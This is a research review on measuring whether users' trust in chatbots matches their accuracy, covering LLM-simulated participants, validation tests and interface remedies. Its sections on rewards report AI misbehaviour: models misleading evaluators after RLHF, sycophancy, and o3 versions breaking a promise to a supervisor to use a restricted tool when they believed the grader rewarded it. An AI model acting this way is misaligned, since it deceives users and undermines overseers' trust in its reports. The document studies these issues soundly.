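Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask LLMs to act as the participants. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this approach in October by trying to replicate REL-A.I., the trivia game in which people see only the opening of an agent's answer and decide whether to rely on it. Their paper, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compares models' decisions with 15 published rates of human reliance, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty.

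Some models hardly resembled people. The smallest model never relied on the agent, and Phi 3.5 relied on unsure-sounding answers about college mathematics 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for people. Wang and Hu also tried balancing the order of the two options, but the best model with this method, Mistral Small, was still off from people's reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

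Mistral Small did not accurately estimate how much people's reliance differs between subjects, which a simulation might get right even if it got the overall level of reliance wrong. Its estimates of these differences were wrong by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu calculated that two studies of 50 real people would typically differ by 3.5 points.

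Asking the models to play people with different habits did not solve the problem. It reduced Phi 3.5's error in overall reliance from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. Wang and Hu did not test any leading models, and the original study published only averages. Stronger models might do better, but researchers would have to check them against people first. They would also have to check any conversion that corrects a model's replies against human data not used to fit it.

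Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones. The same agent's success rate varied from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model played the customer. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rates with simulated and real US customers differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks rated hardest, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with real customers and never with simulated ones.

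Some of that last difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers rated each task's difficulty using only five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail all five about a third of the time. The simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average error of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), and chance is a less plausible explanation for that gap.

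Simulated users can also exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) had four models predict real people's survey answers from details such as age, education and politics. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than a simple table of the most common answer among similar people. They exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold, and the more capable models were no better in this respect. A researcher who used such simulations to test whether older people trust chatbots less could easily overestimate the difference greatly or find one that does not exist.

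The most favourable evidence concerns rankings. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models stand in for people in adaptations of five earlier studies, mostly of how AI systems should explain themselves. The models' rankings of the options had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. For the study of reliance, the average was 0.67.

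They compare this to using two inaccurate thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer as long as their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. Similarly, a simulation can rank two explanations correctly if its errors on the two differ by less than people's actual results do.

The reliance result is weaker than it looks because the study ranked only three options, and a random ranking of three would reach a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. The study also left a second reliance task out of the main result because the models could do it well without advice, so they were poor stand-ins for people who need help. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to supplement tests with people, not replace them. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which simulates people's ratings of their mental workload, reaches a similar conclusion.

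Simulated users may therefore be useful for finding confusing instructions or choosing which designs to test first. They are not reliable for estimating a signed gap, because that requires getting the level of confidence right as well as the order.

### A validation plan

Five tests can show whether a measured gap reflects a real mismatch between users' trust and the model's trustworthiness. The researcher should decide before running them how large a change would count as a failure.

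| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Tests the same people on the same model version again, with new questions of equal difficulty | People's gaps change substantially although nothing else has |
| Vary quality | Secretly makes the model more or less accurate without changing its style | Users' confidence stays the same |
| Vary style | Changes length, tone or references without changing accuracy | Users' confidence changes |
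| Use new people and tasks | Applies the same method, including any conversion, without adjusting it | The gap changes sign, or the conversion stops working |
| Predict outcomes | Records later decisions and the harm they cause | The gap predicts them no better than the model's accuracy alone |

One experiment can vary both quality and style. In this made-up result, each figure is users' average confidence:

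| | Plain answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 90% of the time | 78% | 87% |
| Model right 60% of the time | 72% | 81% |

When accuracy falls by 30 points, users' confidence falls by only 6, whereas polishing the answers raises it by 9, so users are responding more to style than to quality. If the standard deviation of people's average confidence is about 20 points, the researcher needs two groups of about 63 people each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them.

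Jones and colleagues used the same model throughout to keep the style similar, but they also told it to be as persuasive as possible, so its errors were probably more convincing than ordinary ones. Researchers who plant errors should get participants' consent to some deception and give them the correct answers afterwards, as Jones and colleagues did.

If users' confidence in a model doesn't follow its quality, the measure may be poor or users may have been unable to tell how good the model was. Comparing them with a group that receives feedback on the correct answers can show which. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in real life. With feedback, the average rating was 4.1 out of 7 for the model that had been right and 2.5 for the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due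 to chance. Because the scale detected a difference when participants had feedback, the result without feedback is more likely due to a lack of information than a poor measure.

Style is likely to cause problems. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two answers they found more trustworthy. Many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were made up or irrelevant. Adding useless references to half the answers would therefore be a simple way to test for this.

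Here too, users may be misjudging the answers, or the measure may be flawed. People may believe that a polished answer is more likely to be right, or they may rate it higher because they enjoyed reading it. Letting them bet on whether the answers are right helps to distinguish the two. If polish raises the ratings but not the bets, the ratings partly measure how much people liked the answer.

Tests with new people and tasks should include the people and tasks for which the result matters most. Researchers who developed a method with students and trivia questions might next test it with nurses and questions about drug doses. The gap between trust and trustworthiness may well change in size, because the model and its users will both perform differently. But if the same nurses seem too trusting on one random half of the questions and too cautious on the other, the measure is too unstable to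 use.

Predicting outcomes is the hardest test for ratings of trust, and they do not always pass it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who discussed a charitable donation rated LLM advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But their donations were about the same whether they had talked to an LLM, a person or nobody. The ratings may still have been right, because the two kinds of adviser suggested almost identical amounts, and if neither changed people's decisions, greater trust in one could have had little effect.

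*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an LLM's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the LLM when they used the interface, but their reliance on the answers did not change significantly. One proposed explanation is that they trusted the LLM less but the whole system more. Researchers therefore have to check that the trust rating and the decision concern the same thing.

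To test whether the gap predicts harm, researchers should calculate it from one set of answers and count harmful mistakes in a later set. If both come from the same answers and the model happens to do unusually badly on them, both the gap and the number of mistakes will rise, and they will seem related even if users' beliefs make no difference. Even an accurately measured gap may not predict mistakes, because better calibration does not always lead to better decisions. Researchers should also record harm separately for each type of question, because a gap of +5 points on visa rules could harm Ruth more than a gap of +20 on restaurant tips.

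## Using the measures to change a model or its interface

When users trust a chatbot more than they should, its maker can improve the model or persuade users to expect less of it. Either can bring the signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) to zero, but so can changes that help nobody. For example, a chatbot that is usually wrong has a gap of zero if users expect it to be wrong that often.

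Suppose an airline's passengers can act on a chatbot's answer immediately or spend 20 minutes checking it with staff, who are always right. A passenger who acts on a wrong answer loses an hour. The table compares four possible changes, using made-up figures for 100 questions.

| | Accuracy | Users' confidence | Signed gap | Right answers checked | Wrong answers checked | Minutes lost per question |
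|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 85% | +15 | 14 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 18.4 |
| Better model | 85% | 85% | 0 | 17 of 85 | 3 of 15 | 11.2 |
| General warning | 70% | 70% | 0 | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 18.8 |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 70% | 70% | 0 | 16 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 11.6 |
| Much worse model that everyone distrusts | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 20.0 |

All four changes close the gap, but the general warning and the much worse model leave passengers worse off than before. The general warning and the marks on doubtful answers lead to the same accuracy, gap and number of checks, so we can tell which is better only by comparing the time lost.

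The time lost can also be misleading on its own. It is almost the same with the better model as with the marks, but if the staff went on strike, passengers would lose 9 minutes per question with the better model and 18 with the other. A study of any change should therefore report the model's actual performance, the gap and the quality of users' decisions together.

### Rewarding only what users perceive

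Users' approval is much easier to collect than proof that an answer is right, so developers often train models on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people can't spot an error, this process can reward the LLM for making it.

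Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

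For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one imitating people's judgements of similar arguments and the other imitating chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests.

| | Questions, rewarded for convincing arguments | Questions, rewarded for general preferences | Programs |
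|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the progress seen by a developer who tracked only approval would have been illusory. With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes per answer both before and after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

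After RLHF, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One faulty program passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the program generated before RLHF passed 58.3 percent. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

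People may also reward a model for taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version endorsed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other disapproved of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated their behaviour as 1.04 points more right than people who talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

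Yet they trusted the sycophantic version more. They rated its abilities 8 percent higher and its morals, which included integrity and goodwill, 9 percent higher. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. A company that rewarded a model for any of these ratings would be encouraging sycophancy.

The experiment had no neutral version, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking a harsh critic. Also, nobody could establish who was right in these private conflicts. But the results were similar in two experiments with imaginary disputes, in which users of an online forum had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong.

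Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as how far its output leads users to infer good intentions. They rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models' average error rate on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when it stated a false belief. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is mostly higher than these averages.

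The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so warmth is a more likely cause of the warm models' additional errors than the extra training. Instructing two models to be warm, instead of training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

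Standard tests would have missed most of the damage, because the warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and, apart from the smallest model, in general knowledge. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did not measure users' trust, so their study shows that warmth can make a model less trustworthy but not how much it widens the gap between trust and trustworthiness.

Models can also learn to please the automated grader that scores their output during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents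 said the reverse.

Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by using a restricted tool, after promising a supervisor not to use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives a formula that applies here:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when their preferences are reversed

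The early version broke its promise in 40 percent of runs when the documents said the grader favoured finishing the task, and in 24 percent when they said it favoured honesty, a grader gap of 16 points. The late version's rates were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. To check the method, the team used a choice between two coding styles to test a different model, which other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

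The o3 versions were never products, and safety training might have changed the result. But the late version would have looked honest to developers in any test where it expected the grader to reward honesty. So developers can't tell from a good test score alone whether a model is reliably honest or is honest only when it expects a reward. If a model were rewarded according to users' trust ratings, the users would in effect be the grader.

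### Whether remedies help users tell right answers from wrong ones

A change to the interface can look successful just because users accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an airline tries two remedies:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.65 |
| Remedy that lowers trust in everything | 60 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 0.65 |
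| Remedy that improves discrimination | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0.74 |

The first remedy makes users accept 3 fewer wrong answers but reject 12 more right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The second makes them accept 4 fewer wrong answers and reject 2 more right ones, so it is worthwhile as long as accepting a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as rejecting a right one.

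**Warnings and friction.** *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment that compared three remedies with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars, before and after receiving advice. One group saw a disclaimer encouraging them to check the advice, and another saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. A third group had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it.

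The remedies reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Leaving out the direct answer helped people keep their own good answers in both tasks, but they needed significantly more time.

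In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after a bad decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a good one. Asking users whether a remedy helped would therefore be a poor way to evaluate it.

The participants answered on their own first, so the remedies might have more effect on someone who reads a chatbot's answer straight away. But the remedies might have less effect if they appear as often as the warnings in the CRiDiT prototype.

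Labelling advice as coming from AI seems to lower trust without reducing the advice's influence. In one of the experiments with imaginary disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from AI, although AI had written all of it. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who thought it came from AI trusted the source's abilities 0.56 points less and the source's morals 1.09 points less. But sycophantic advice affected their views of the dispute about as much as it affected the other participants' views.

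**Expressed uncertainty.** Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence improved discrimination in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, but other ways of showing uncertainty have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no display of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

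Shading made people agree with the model more often. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored only 50 percent. Scores for each step made people less likely to check other sources, perhaps because examining the steps felt like checking. Scores for the steps or for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

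The signals themselves may have been poor, so this result doesn't show that uncertainty is useless to people. The researchers deliberately kept answers in which the model was confident but wrong, as models often are. The shading also reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a statement was to be true. Researchers should calculate the AUROC of a signal before testing a display of it on people, because no display can make a signal useful if it is barely better than guessing.

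The exact wording of an uncertainty statement also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

**Source links.** The evidence for source links is more encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source links were associated with less over-reliance. This would show that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones only if people also kept accepting the right ones.

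*Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase users' trust in an answer even when they give it little support. A trial of links should therefore include some that don't support the answer, and record how many users open them and how long they spend reading.

**Training for users.** Researchers have tested courses and tutorials less than changes to the interface. In He and colleagues' experiment, a tutorial improved people's self-assessment but did not make their reliance more appropriate. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested short messages about what LLMs are and reports only "nuanced effects" on reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest educational games and plain summaries of what a model does well and badly, but they did not test either.

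Practice with immediate feedback may be the most promising approach. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, it helped people learn to interpret a simulated system's confidence. An airline could let passengers judge 20 real answers and then show them which were wrong. A fair trial would compare these passengers with people who spent the same time on something else, and test both groups on new questions a month later.

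### Protecting a measure that has become a target

Any of these measures can become less informative once a company starts trying to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the company rewards low ECE, for example, its model can score perfectly by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score is harder to exploit this way, and so is the average of EURO over every level of confidence a user might require. For a model that is right half the time, Subramani and colleagues report that a constant estimate of 50 percent has an average EURO of 0.75, while a perfect estimator scores 1. By the same formula, an estimator that assigns 75 percent to right answers and 25 percent to wrong ones scores 0.94.

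A company that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best result can overestimate how good that design is, even with a good measure. Suppose an airline tests 20 designs that all have the same true gap, and the random error in each result has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the lowest measured gap will be about 5.6 points below the true one. The airline can avoid this mistake by retesting the chosen design on users whose results were not used to choose it.

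Testing a change also requires held-out tasks. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, two simple tests determined each program's reward. The researchers knew that the programs had not really improved because they also ran the full set, which averaged 34 tests. For the warm models, new questions of the usual kind would not have been enough, because the largest losses came when users sounded sad or stated false beliefs. Held-out tasks should therefore include situations the company did not have in mind when it made the change.

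The last safeguard is to measure an outcome that nobody has optimised for, such as how many of the airline's passengers pay an unexpected fee after using the chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that some outcomes take days or weeks to appear, especially for advice and planning, so a survey at the end of a conversation may come too early. Measuring outcomes from ordinary use also gives some protection against a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being graded, although a model could respond the same way to signs of monitoring during ordinary use.

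In this made-up example, the airline adjusts its chatbot three times to reduce the gap in a panel of regular testers:

| | Gap in the panel | Gap with new users and tasks | Unexpected fees per 1,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +15 | +15 | 40 |
| Version 1 | +8 | +9 | 31 |
| Version 2 | +3 | +8 | 30 |
| Version 3 | 0 | +10 | 36 |

The other two columns suggest that version 2 is the better choice, even though version 3 is perfect by the panel's results. The airline may have changed too much in version 3, perhaps by adopting wording that suited its testers but not other passengers. But if the airline chooses version 2 for its low number of fees, it makes that number a target too, so it should count the fees again among passengers whose results did not influence the choice.
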